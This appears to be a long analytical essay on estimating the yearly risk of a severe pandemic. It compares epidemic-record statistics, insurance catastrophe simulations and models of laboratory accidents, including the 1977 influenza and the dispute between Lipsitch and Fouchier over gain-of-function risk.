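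When travel is rare, making it ten times as common brings the first exported case forward by about ln(10)/r, where r is the epidemic's exponential growth rate. This is about 3.3 times the period in which cases double, or 17 days if they double every five days. A 90% cut in travel delays the first exported case by the same amount. For a fast-growing epidemic, even a huge change in travel therefore shifts the date by only a few weeks.

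The influenza pandemic of 1889–90 travelled by rail and steamship and still circled the world in about four months. COVID-19 spread faster. According to *The urgency of addressing zoonotic diseases surveillance*, more than 118,000 cases had been recorded when WHO declared it a pandemic on 11 March 2020, about ten weeks after the first reports from Wuhan. Both diseases spread worldwide long before anyone could have made and distributed a vaccine.

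Travel can make a larger difference to an outbreak that would otherwise die out locally. Suppose 200 people are each infectious for five days, for a total of 1,000 infectious days. If an infectious person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of travelling abroad each day, the chance of exporting at least one case is about 10%. With ten times as much travel, it is 63%. Not every exported case starts a new epidemic, but W can rise substantially for pathogens that once stayed in one region.

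### When travel spreads immunity

Thompson and colleagues argued in 2019 that frequent travel might also reduce the chance of a large pandemic, by spreading immunity before a deadly strain appears. They modelled a mild strain followed by a deadlier related strain in connected populations. When people travelled often, the mild strain reached more places and left more people partly immune to the deadly one, so major epidemics of the deadly strain became less likely and could also be smaller.

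A simplified calculation shows how strong this protection can be. Suppose the mild strain has infected 60% of people and each of them is half as likely as before to catch the deadly strain. If the deadly strain has an R of 1.5 in a population with no immunity, prior exposure lowers it to 1.05, and the epidemic infects about 8% of people instead of 58%. If R starts at 3, the same immunity lowers it only to 2.1, and the epidemic infects about 77% of people instead of 94%.

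Immunity from a milder related pathogen is more likely to outweigh faster spread when the milder one arrives first, its protection is strong and lasts until the deadly strain appears, and the deadly strain is only moderately contagious. Influenza sometimes meets these conditions because related strains circulate constantly. Faster spread matters more when the pathogen is new to humans, when it evades existing immunity, or when the deadly strain gets a head start. COVID-19 was closer to this situation. Earlier exposure can also be harmful, as with dengue, where a second infection with a different type is often more severe.

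More travel therefore lowers the risk from some pathogens and raises it from others. Estimating the overall effect requires judging which kind is likely to cause the next pandemic.

### How many people die

Medicine has improved enormously since 1918, but influenza death records do not show a steady decline in pandemic severity. In *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves*, Schroeder, Lazarakis and colleagues (2023) studied England and Wales from 1838 to 2000. Peak yearly death rates were around 500 per million in the pandemics of 1847–48 and 1890–91, and less than a third of that in 1957–59 and 1968–70. The rate in 1918–19 was several times higher than in 1890–91, despite medical advances in between. Differences between the viruses can therefore matter more than decades of medical progress, but five pandemics are too few to separate the two effects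 reliably.

The count also depends on when a pandemic ends. In the British cities that Schroeder and colleagues examined, influenza outbreaks in the decade after the main waves of 1918–19 killed nearly as many people as those waves. Risk stayed high for about two decades. The researchers think both immunity and living conditions help explain why some cities suffered more than others.

Antibiotics would probably save many victims of a virus like the 1918 virus, because influenza often leads to bacterial pneumonia. They also make a repeat of the Black Death much less likely, since they can usually cure plague if patients receive them early. But bacteria evolve resistance, and Jones and colleagues found that new resistant strains had become more frequent. Intensive care and oxygen save patients who would once have died, but in a pandemic hospitals can run out of beds, staff and supplies within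 weeks.

COVID-19 was the first test of modern medicine against a pandemic virus with little existing immunity. Companies had vaccines ready in less than a year, far faster than for any earlier new disease. Still, Schroeder and colleagues give British death rates of about 450 per million for the Delta wave and 867 for the Omicron wave, both of which came after vaccination had begun. These rates are comparable to or higher than those at the influenza peaks of the nineteenth century. Worldwide, countries reported about 7 million deaths, and estimates based on excess mortality are much higher.

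Age is part of the explanation. Suppose everyone catches an infection that kills 0.1% of people under 65 and 5% of older people. It would kill about 0.35% of a population in which one person in 20 is over 65, and about 1.1% of a population in which one in five is. Medicine would have to prevent about two-thirds of the deaths in the older population to bring its death rate down to the younger one's. A virus that mainly kills young adults, as influenza did in 1918, would instead kill a larger share of the younger population.

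Outcomes also varied greatly between countries. *Global health 2050* (Jamison, Summers and colleagues, 2024), the report of a commission on health investment, found that vaccines eventually narrowed these differences but didn't come close to eliminating them. It credited much of the success of countries such as Japan to early action, isolation, quarantine and support for people who had to stay at home. These measures don't require advanced medicine, so a poorer country can do better than a rich one.

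A different pandemic could probably hit poor countries harder, relative to rich ones, than COVID-19 did. COVID-19 mostly killed the old, so many poor countries had some protection because their populations were young. The median age at death in 2019 was 65 in sub-Saharan Africa and 84 in western Europe and Canada. Poor countries would not have this protection against a virus that killed children or young adults, and they would still have fewer hospital beds and probably wait longer for vaccines. Better nutrition has helped people in many of these countries survive infections, but obesity and diabetes, which increased the risk of dying from COVID-19, have become more common almost everywhere.

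### When protection gets worse

Medical knowledge rarely disappears, but governments can stop paying for the systems that use it. In 2025 the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, which paid for disease surveillance in many poorer countries. It also cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that companies developed fastest against COVID-19. In January 2026 it left WHO, after long being the organisation's largest funder. Other governments and private companies may replace some of this work. If they don't, health workers will find outbreaks later and have less time to contain them.

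Cuts to surveillance would also distort the record, in the opposite direction from the past half-century. Recorded outbreaks could fall because fewer people were looking for them, even as the chance of a large epidemic rose.

### Changes in different directions

| Stage | Changes that raise the risk | Changes that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into humans | More people and livestock, disturbed habitats, probably climate change | Safer farming, less contact with wild animals |
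| Local spread | Larger and denser cities | Sanitation, earlier detection, isolation and contact tracing |
| Worldwide spread | More air travel | Partial immunity from related strains, in some cases |
| Death | Older populations, drug resistance, overloaded hospitals | Antibiotics, vaccines, intensive care, better nutrition |

Because the four factors multiply, modest disagreements about each can produce a large disagreement about the total. Suppose one analyst attributes most of the recorded rise in spillovers to better detection and multiplies the early twentieth-century values of E, L, W and D by 1.2, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.4. The risk of a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918 is then about 0.6 times what it was. Another analyst, who thinks more of the recorded rise is real and has less confidence in medicine, might choose 3, 1, 1.5 and 0.8, which makes the risk 3.6 times what it was. These numbers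 are invented, but current data would not clearly rule out either set. The analysts agree about travel, but their estimates of the risk differ sixfold, and they disagree about whether it has risen or fallen.

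## How do estimators adjust the epidemic record to the present?

The epidemic record contains hundreds of events, so analysts can measure how the number of events has changed and fit a curve to their sizes, which is impossible for nuclear war. They still have to decide which parts of the record apply to the present. Estimates of the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of 1918 range from about 0.1% to 1%, largely because the estimators chose differently.

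### A fixed distribution and a changing count

The most explicit adjustment comes from Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They listed 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, choosing the start date because death records become more common in the seventeenth century. They had death tolls for 182 of them and knew that another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people each. For the rest they had only dates.

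Estimators measure the size of an epidemic by its intensity, the number of deaths per year for every thousand people in the world. The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 killed about 32 million of the world's roughly 1.9 billion people over three years, an intensity of 5.7.

Next they fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for values above a threshold. It gives the share of epidemics with an intensity above i:

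H(i) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40(i − 0.001)/0.0113)^(−1/1.40)

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics above the threshold of 0.001. At high intensities, H(i) falls in proportion to i^(−0.71), so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. For the intensity of the 1918 pandemic, i = 5.7, the formula gives 0.0035, so about one epidemic in 285 is at least that intense.

The remaining step is to get from single epidemics to years. If n epidemics occur in a year and their intensities are independent, the chance that all of them stay below i is (1 − H(i))^n. In a year with no epidemics, this is 1. Marani and colleagues average it over the years in a 20-year window:

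P₁(i) = (1/20) Σ (1 − H(i))^(n_j)

Here n_j is the number of epidemics in year j, and 1 − P₁(i) is the yearly exceedance probability. When H(i) is small, that probability is very close to H(i) multiplied by the average number of epidemics a year. Marani and colleagues use the same H(i) for every window, so only the number of epidemics can change the result.

| Basis of the estimate | Recurrence time of a 1918-scale epidemic | Chance in 50 years |
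|---|---|---|
| Epidemics recorded around 1918 | 181 years | 24% |
| Epidemics recorded from 2000 to 2019 | 877 years | 5.5% |
| Stationary fit to the whole record | 235 years | 19% |
| The 2000–2019 count, tripled | 292 years | 16% |

These figures imply that the dataset contains about six epidemics for 2000 to 2019, compared with about 30 for the 20 years around 1918. The average for 1600 to 1945 is about 23 per 20 years. Across all the windows since 1600, the yearly chance of a 1918-scale epidemic ranges from 0.11% to 0.89%, and the present is at the bottom of that range.

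### The correction

These are corrected figures. Marani and colleagues originally gave a recurrence time of 91 years for 1918, 400 years for today and 127 years if the present count tripled. The journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* in March 2023, and according to the page for their data, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), revised code fixes an error. The correction cut the estimated 50-year chance from about 12% to 5.5%. The corrected 95% interval for today's recurrence time is 730 to 1,081 years, which doesn't overlap the original interval of 332 to 489 years.

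The corrected version seems to retain at least one older number. Its summary still puts the lifetime chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to COVID-19 at 38%, which the original based on a recurrence time of 209 years and a lifetime of 100 years. That figure was for a pandemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 had been, because modelling suggested that lockdowns and other measures had prevented up to seven-eighths of the deaths in some countries. It doesn't match the corrected main text, where the recurrence time for such a pandemic is 523 years and the lifetime chance is 17%. Nor does it fit a pandemic only as intense as COVID-19 actually was, for which the corrected recurrence time is 129 years, implying a lifetime chance of 54%.

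Others have used the uncorrected numbers. *Linkpost intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, a forum post recommending the paper, repeats the 400-year figure, and a commenter there said the paper had guided their first forecasts of future pandemics.

### Why the recorded count fell

A drop from about 30 epidemics to six seems to conflict with the studies that find disease emergence rising. The findings differ partly because Jones and colleagues counted even small first clusters of cases, while Marani and colleagues counted epidemics, including those of old diseases such as plague that return after dying down. Sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics have prevented many epidemics of these old diseases. More pathogens may therefore be entering humans while a smaller share of them cause epidemics.

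But the number of epidemics may have fallen much more than the risk of a catastrophic one. A fixed intensity distribution gives an outbreak of typhus and a new influenza virus the same one-in-285 chance of becoming as intense as the 1918 pandemic. Suppose 25 of the 30 epidemics around 1918 were outbreaks of old diseases with almost no chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and the other five were caused by new respiratory viruses and carried nearly all the risk. If public health measures eliminated the 25, the number of epidemics would fall by five-sixths, but the risk would hardly change.

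The counting rules may also lower the modern figure. Marani and colleagues merge epidemics of the same disease that overlap in time, wherever they occur. Better reporting reveals more outbreaks that fill the gaps between known ones, so epidemics that would once have been listed separately might now be counted as one. The rules also exclude ongoing epidemics, including HIV, malaria and COVID-19.

Missing records could instead make the estimate too high. Suppose early observers missed half of all epidemics, all of them small. The share that reached 1918's intensity would look twice as high as it was, and the number of epidemics per year half as high. These errors cancel out in an estimate for the past. But if observers now miss nothing, an estimate for the present multiplies an accurate count by an inflated share, so it is twice as high as it should be. Marani and colleagues say that poor reporting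 mainly affects the early part of the record and leaves recent estimates unaffected. That is true of the recent counts, but the estimates also use an intensity distribution that comes entirely from the older data.

The tripling is also a judgement, which Marani and colleagues base on the rise in emerging diseases from 1940 to 2000 that Jones and colleagues reported. The count for 2000 to 2019 should already include any effect of that rise, so multiplying it by three assumes another rise of similar size. It also assumes that three times as many new diseases would produce three times as many epidemics. The tripling brought the risk close to its 1918 level in the original paper, but would leave it well below that level with the corrected figures.

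An analyst who doubts that the modern count is comparable with the older ones might prefer the stationary estimate of 235 years, which comes from the same record and implies a risk nearly four times as high.

### Holding severity fixed

Marani and colleagues wanted to describe how epidemics behave without medical intervention, so they left out those that ended because of vaccines or effective treatment. Because it was often hard to tell how an epidemic had ended, they excluded everything after 1945 from the intensity distribution. But the six recent epidemics occurred in a world with modern medicine, which probably stopped other outbreaks from growing large enough to count. The 877-year estimate therefore combines a modern frequency with intensities from before penicillin was widely available.

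They justify the fixed distribution by pointing out that one curve fits many diseases over nearly four orders of magnitude of intensity. But a curve can fit pooled data well even if epidemics in 1650 and 1900 followed somewhat different distributions, so the fit supports a fixed distribution less than it seems to. Their dataset contains 35 epidemics since 1945 with known death tolls, which someone could use to check whether the distribution has changed. If it had, it would be hard to tell whether medicine or a different mix of diseases caused the change.

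If modern medicine halved the intensity of every epidemic, the chance of reaching an intensity of 5.7 would fall by only 39%, and the recurrence time would rise from 877 years to about 1,440. The effect is this small because the distribution of intensity has a heavy tail, so epidemics twice as intense are not much rarer.

The published interval of 730 to 1,081 years covers very little of this uncertainty. To produce it, Marani and colleagues changed each recorded intensity at random by up to 50% in either direction and refitted the curve 10,000 times. The interval leaves out the chance variation in a count of about six epidemics, which alone is compatible with recurrence times from roughly 400 to 2,400 years. It also treats the 1918–20 death toll as fixed. Estimates range from 20 million to 100 million, and defining a 1918-scale event by those two figures changes today's recurrence time to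 about 630 and 1,980 years, respectively.

### A severity curve for influenza

To work out how much to spend on preparation, economists need the average number of deaths a year, so they have to estimate the whole range of severities. In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) did this for influenza alone. They found six moderate pandemics since the 1700s that each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, and one severe pandemic, in 1918.

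For 1918 they used a death toll of at least 20 million, or 1.1% of humanity. They thought the true figure was probably far higher, because India alone lost 14 million people. That would be about 70% of the 20 million deaths, an implausible share for a country with 18% of the world's population.

One severe pandemic can't determine how often such events happen. Fan and colleagues took the yearly chance of a 1918-scale pandemic from a model built for the insurance industry, which put it at 0.5% to 1.0%, or 22% to 39% over 50 years. They also fitted the severe end of their curve to the results of earlier models. Their curve agrees with an earlier estimate that a 1918-type pandemic would kill 21 million to 33 million people in 2015 and recur every 100 to 200 years. This agreement is not an independent test, because they had used results from the same source to fit the curve.

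They estimate an average of 720,000 deaths a year. Most of these deaths come from rare, severe pandemics, for which there is the least historical evidence. They adjust only modestly for present conditions, by applying historical death rates to today's larger population. Any allowance for modern medicine or travel in their estimates for severe pandemics comes from the models they borrowed.

### Simulating outbreaks in today's world

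Catastrophe models are computer simulations that insurers have long used for storms and earthquakes. Modellers simulate thousands of possible events under present conditions and count how often losses exceed a given size, rather than fitting a curve to past losses. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, applies this method to influenza, new coronaviruses, and a group of viruses that includes Ebola. Most of these researchers have worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company.

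Each simulated epidemic begins with one infected person. The computer randomly draws the pathogen's traits, including how contagious and deadly it is. It then simulates the infection's daily spread through thousands of local populations, linked by commuting and by air travel based on real data. Countries differ in how well prepared they are, and vaccines may arrive after a delay. The researchers repeated this until they had 100,000 simulated versions of the coming year.

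| Yearly chance of at least this many deaths | Deaths from a respiratory pandemic | Deaths per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6 million | 7.2 |
| 2% | 35 million | 45 |
| 1% | 68 million | 86 |
| 0.5% | 110 million | 150 |
| 0.1% | 220 million | 280 |

The average is 2.5 million deaths a year. Influenza accounts for 1.6 million of these, more than twice Fan and colleagues' figure. About half of the simulated respiratory epidemics kill only 120 people on average, while the 1.4% that kill more than 50 million people cause 68% of all the deaths. Jamison and colleagues relied on this kind of background research when they called the continuing risk of death from pandemics exceptionally high.

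Madhav and colleagues also estimate a 2% to 3% yearly chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19. They mention 6.5 million reported deaths, but their results give a 4.5% chance of more than 8 million. A 2% to 3% chance corresponds to roughly 20 million to 35 million deaths, so their estimate makes sense only if COVID-19 killed several times as many people as countries reported. Marani and colleagues use reported deaths to estimate a recurrence time of 129 years for COVID-19, or about 0.8% a year. Using the World Health Organization's estimate of 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 would lengthen it to roughly 270 years.

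### Judgement inside the simulation

Simulation lets researchers replace the travel, population and health care of 1918 with those of today, but it still relies on the historical frequency of epidemics. According to Disease Control Priorities' *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response Chapter 2 Annexes*, the modellers use either the time between past events or the number per year to estimate how often epidemics start. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully account for the apparent rise in spillovers from animals. Their approach is almost the opposite of that of Marani and colleagues, who let the frequency change and keep severity fixed.

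Many of the inputs rest on good evidence. Researchers have repeatedly measured how contagious influenza is, and nearly three-quarters of the simulated influenza viruses have a starting R between 1.7 and 2.1. Where data are poor, the modellers use expert opinion. The share of influenza cases that die can range from less than 0.02% to 29%, and the few extreme draws strongly affect the average death toll.

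In the simulation, public health measures against an influenza pandemic begin after 4 to 12 weeks and reduce transmission by only 3% to 10%. In a simple epidemic model, a 10% cut in R, from 2 to 1.8, lowers the share of people infected from about 80% to 73%. During COVID-19, many governments reduced transmission far more than that, at least for a time. The simulation overstates deaths if they would do so again for a deadly influenza virus, but it may not if people would refuse to accept such measures a second time.

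The published intervals don't reflect these choices. Madhav and colleagues calculated them by drawing smaller sets of years from the same 100,000, so the intervals show how much the results vary within one version of the model. They did not report an interval for the average of 2.5 million because doing so would suggest false precision. They also compared the model with past events and tested its sensitivity to different inputs, but most of the code is proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the simulation with different assumptions.

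### Checking the results against history

Past data can test the parts of the simulation that deal with common events, such as how quickly infections spread along air routes, and can roughly check its rate of large pandemics. The simulation gives a 4.5% yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills more than 0.1% of humanity. At that rate, we would expect between five and six in the 126 years from 1900 to 2025. There were two, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, since Fan and colleagues put the death tolls of the other influenza pandemics below 0.1%. At the simulated rate, the chance of two or fewer is about 8%.

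The results for Ebola and similar viruses support the same conclusion. Madhav and colleagues estimate an 8.1% yearly chance that an epidemic of these viruses will kill at least 10,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. At that rate, about four such epidemics would be expected in the 50 years after scientists identified Ebola in 1976. Only one occurred, in West Africa from 2013 to 2016. If the estimated rate were right, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 9%.

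Neither check is strong enough to reject the simulation. The modellers would also expect the past to look safer than the present, because there were fewer people and much less air travel for most of that time. An estimate higher than history suggests could correctly adjust for these changes, or it could exaggerate the risk. Both explanations fit the historical record, so only future pandemics could distinguish them, and with an annual probability of a few per cent, that would take decades.

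The estimates also refer to slightly different events, which accounts for some of the disagreement:

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues, 2000–2019 count | Intensity of 1918, or 1.7% of humanity over three years | 0.11% | 5.5% |
| Marani and colleagues, stationary fit | The same | 0.43% | 19% |
| Fan and colleagues | Scale of 1918, at least 1.1% of humanity | 0.5% to 1.0% | 22% to 39% |
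| Madhav and colleagues | More than 1% of humanity | 0.8% | 33% |
| Madhav and colleagues, interpolated | At least 1.7% of humanity | About 0.4% | About 18% |

The simulation and the stationary fit give almost the same estimate for a pandemic that kills 1.7% of humanity, though their methods are so different that this may be a coincidence. Still, Marani and colleagues' present estimate is the outlier, and it is low because the number of recorded epidemics has fallen.

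### Heavy tails and the limits of the record

The methods differ most on the worst pandemics. In Madhav and colleagues' simulation, a death toll of 220 million is about three times as large as one of 68 million and ten times as rare. On Marani and colleagues' curve, an epidemic about three times as intense is only a little more than twice as rare. The simulation therefore gives a higher risk for a pandemic like 1918, but the two estimates are close for one that kills 2.8% of humanity over three years, at 0.1% a year in the simulation and 0.08% on the curve. If both are extended to a pandemic that kills 10% of humanity, the order reverses, with about 0.03% a year on the curve and less than 0.01% in the simulation. No epidemic since 1600 has come near that size, so neither of these last two figures has any direct support.

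In a 2020 study, Cirillo and Taleb analysed epidemics from about 2,500 years and found that the distribution of death tolls has a tail so heavy that the past average is a poor guide to future tolls. They also criticised epidemic models that produce a single forecast and ignore extreme outcomes. Madhav and colleagues partly meet this objection by drawing inputs from wide distributions, but the simulated tail can only be as heavy as those distributions allow.

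The size of the population limits the number of deaths in an epidemic, as it does in a war. It also limits the intensity of an epidemic that lasts at least a year to 1,000 deaths per thousand people per year, although Marani and colleagues prefer intensity partly because they treat it as having no limit. On their curve, raising the highest possible intensity from 100 to 1,000 nearly doubles the average intensity of an epidemic. Almost half of the expected deaths would then come from epidemics that kill more than a tenth of humanity a year, or from the part of smaller epidemics' range that can't be checked against data.

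New events can also make the tail look heavier. Madhav and colleagues fitted a distribution to outbreaks of dangerous animal viruses from 1970 to 1995, then extended the data to 2010 and 2020, and the tail grew longer each time. The larger sample might have revealed a tail that was always there, or outbreaks might have become more severe. The researchers suspect both. The West African Ebola epidemic killed about 40 times as many people as the deadliest earlier Ebola outbreak, so the previous maximum would have been a very poor guide to the worst case.

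David Manheim argued in 2018 that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record suggests. One reason to agree is that the record is short for events this rare. If no pandemic has killed a tenth of humanity since 1600, the 95% upper limit on a constant hazard is about 0.7% a year. Another reason is that oceans and slow travel once protected most people from a pathogen that emerged on another continent. Smallpox and measles killed a large share of people who had no immunity when Europeans carried them to the Americas in the sixteenth century, but Marani and colleagues' data begin too late to include the first of those epidemics.

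A longer record would give analysts more extreme events from which to estimate the tail, but they would have to make larger adjustments to apply those events to the present. Going back to the fourteenth century, for example, would add the Black Death, which antibiotics could now largely control, and several more centuries in which no infection could cross the world in a day.

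## What has laboratory biotechnology added that the record barely contains?

Laboratories have created ways for a pandemic to start that barely existed before the twentieth century. A researcher can catch a pathogen at work and pass it on, or someone can release one on purpose. These routes exist alongside the natural one, so their hazard rates add:

λ = λ_N + λ_A + λ_D

The terms are the expected yearly numbers of pandemics that begin naturally, through a research accident and through deliberate release.

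An analyst who multiplies the natural base rate by a factor to account for laboratories needs a factor of 1 + (λ_A + λ_D)/λ_N, where λ_A, λ_D and λ_N are the annual rates of accidental, deliberate and natural pandemics. This factor depends on the natural rate as much as on the laboratories. Suppose accidents and attacks together add 0.1% a year to the risk of a pandemic on the scale of 1918. If the natural rate is 0.11% a year, Marani and colleagues' corrected estimate for the present, the factor is about 1.9. If it is 1.0%, the top of Fan and colleagues' range, the factor is 1.1. Using a fixed factor would also imply that preventing natural spillovers through safer farming reduces the risk from laboratories.

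All three routes share some later stages, since aircraft can carry any contagious pathogen. But the pathogens may differ in severity, because an accident releases whatever a laboratory happens to keep, while an attacker could choose something deadly.

The epidemic record from 1600 to 1945 gives almost no information about the two new terms, because very few laboratories could have released a pandemic virus then. The absence of laboratory pandemics in that period is therefore almost no evidence that the risk is low today.

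### The 1977 influenza

The clearest candidate for a pandemic caused by research began in 1977. H1N1 influenza had disappeared from humans in 1957, when another subtype replaced it. It reappeared in northeast China in May 1977 and spread around the world, mostly infecting people too young to have been exposed to it before. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences*, a 2024 paper, reports that its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, and 27 years of unnoticed circulation should have changed it far more, so someone had probably kept it in a freezer.

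How the virus got out is less clear. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, think it nearly certain that people introduced it, but they consider an accident, a live-vaccine trial and deliberate release all reasonable explanations. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) treats it as an accidental release and notes that many samples were sensitive to temperature, a sign of the weakened viruses used in live vaccines. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* (2024) describes all such theories as unconfirmed.

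The right measure of exposure depends on how the pandemic started. A laboratory escape belongs in a rate per laboratory-year. If a vaccine trial started the pandemic, the relevant exposure is the number of people who received live vaccines, and better laboratory containment might not have prevented it.

### Known escapes

Other escapes ended quickly. In 1978 smallpox from a medical school in Birmingham, England, killed one person. SARS infected researchers in Taiwan, Singapore and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. It spread from the two infected in Beijing to six or 11 other people, depending on the source. The first case identified was one researcher's mother, who died. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk after a misunderstanding about a filter removed for cleaning. Manheim and Lewis put the deaths at more than 100, but anthrax rarely passes between people, so the leak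 could not have started a pandemic.

"High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016" lists 71 accidental and deliberate incidents involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or need similar safeguards. Many are minor, such as a broken flask or a missing mouse. Of the accidents, only the 1977 influenza and the Beijing infections clearly spread from person to person in the wider community.

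The dates in the catalogue mostly reflect where people looked for incidents. Fourteen incidents come from the 25 years before 2000 and 57 from the next 17 years, a sixfold rise in the yearly rate. But 28 of the 71 fall between 2003 and 2006, the years for which a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, obtained American laboratory records. Most of the incidents are American, partly because investigators in the United States can request such records. Manheim and Lewis call their list a lower bound, and they found only three of its incidents in a 2019 review of the medical literature.

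Mandatory reporting produces much larger counts. In *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) counted 361 confirmed exposures in Canada from 2016 to 2022, five times the number of incidents Manheim and Lewis counted worldwide over 42 years. The Canadian figure also includes exposures to ordinary pathogens. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* reports three confirmed infections that year, two of them with common gut bacteria, and no exposures to the most dangerous class of pathogen. Exposure counts can therefore rise or fall substantially without any change in pandemic risk.

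### Does COVID-19 count?

Investigators have not settled the origin of COVID-19. WHO's 27-member expert panel reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggests the virus came from animals (WHO, 2025). WHO's director-general said all hypotheses, including a laboratory leak, must stay open. China had not supplied the early genetic sequences or the details of work at Wuhan's laboratories that WHO had requested.

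American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In January 2025 the CIA moved towards a laboratory origin, but with low confidence (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). According to a memo from that month, the FBI and the Department of Energy also favoured a laboratory origin (quoted by Hart in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter that favours the laboratory theory). Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still thought that contact with an animal was more likely. The agencies had reached no definitive conclusion by June 2026, when the government released more records (Çebi Demir, 2026, *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*). They had earlier judged that the virus was not developed as a weapon (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Unclassified Summary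 of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*), so the dispute is about whether COVID-19 belongs in λ_N or λ_A.

The table shows how much this matters for the 50 years from 1976 to 2025. The last column adds half an event, as in the estimates for nuclear war.

| Pandemics counted as research accidents | Base rate a year | With half an event added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% |
| Either the 1977 influenza or COVID-19 | 2% | 3% |
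| Both | 4% | 5% |

An analyst could instead count each pandemic in proportion to the chance that research caused it. Someone who gives a 90% chance for the 1977 influenza and 30% for COVID-19 has 1.2 expected events, or 2.4% a year. Raising COVID-19 to 70% gives 3.2%. The difference is proportionally larger for pandemics that kill millions, because the 1977 influenza was fairly mild, which leaves COVID-19 as the only candidate. The same two chances for COVID-19 then give 0.6% and 1.4% a year.

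Reclassifying COVID-19 from a natural pandemic to a laboratory one doesn't change the total number of past pandemics, but it can affect a forecast if the two hazards are changing at different rates. An analyst who thinks that risky research has doubled would double the laboratory hazard's contribution to the forecast but not the natural hazard's.

### A model of laboratory accidents

With so few pandemics to count, researchers have modelled the steps that lead to one. The basic model is

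λ_A = N × i × p

where N is the number of laboratories doing the work, i is the number of infections per laboratory-year, and p is the chance that an infection starts a pandemic.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, applied this approach to research that makes influenza viruses more transmissible in mammals. They took i, the chance of an infection per laboratory-year, from American reports on dangerous pathogens for 2004 to 2010. The reports include four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years, so i is about 0.2%. For p, the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic, they used 5% to 60%, from models of how influenza would spread from one infected worker. Multiplying i by p gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. At those rates,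 ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one infection and roughly a 1% to 11% chance of causing a pandemic.

In another count, which gave a higher figure, government laboratories at an American institute recorded three accidental infections in 634,500 working hours, or about one per 100 years of full-time work. That rate implies a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per full-time worker each year.

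Lipsitch and Inglesby then multiplied the risk by the possible deaths, assuming that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of humanity and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They report a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but their inputs give a low end of about 17 million, which also fits their lowest expected toll of 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam who does this kind of research, started from the same American reports. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he estimated that an infection would spread beyond his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. Per laboratory-year, his estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

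One can find the source of the gap by dividing it into steps:

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four infections involved a virus | 4 | Count, using one infection as a ceiling |
| Ten workers, against an average of 34 per laboratory | 3.4 | Count |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination of staff | 2.9 | Studies of ordinary influenza vaccines |
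| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Studies of treated patients |
| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 100 | Assumption with some clinical support |
| Quarantine after an exposure | 100 | Laboratory policy and typical numbers of contacts |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic influenza | 2 | Animal experiments and judgement |

The first two rows come from counts and account for a factor of only about 14, while the two factors of 100 together account for a factor of 10,000. Fouchier acknowledges that nobody knows how much safer the cabinets and training make his laboratory, and he considers his factor of 10 conservative.

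### Weighing the two estimates

The absence of viral infections from the reports supports a smaller reduction in the estimated infection rate than Fouchier made. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, point out that when no infections occur, the true rate could be as high as three divided by the number of laboratory-years. That gives 0.15% here, only slightly below their original 0.2%. They add that viruses have infected workers at high-containment laboratories in other countries, and that laboratories often fail to report infections.

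Another problem with the reports, which both sides acknowledge, is that the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other biosafety levels, while the four infections come from level 3 alone. The true rate for level 3 must therefore be higher than 0.2%, though nobody can tell by how much without a separate count of level 3 laboratories.

A larger problem is that Fouchier's safeguards can fail together. Staff take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine only if someone notices the exposure. In his calculation, these two measures divide the risk by 500. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, they divide it by only about 10, which makes the final estimate about 50 times higher. In Beijing, doctors first identified SARS in a researcher's mother, although that laboratory had much weaker safeguards than Fouchier's. Manheim and Lewis also cite a review that found no obvious direct cause for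 most laboratory infections.

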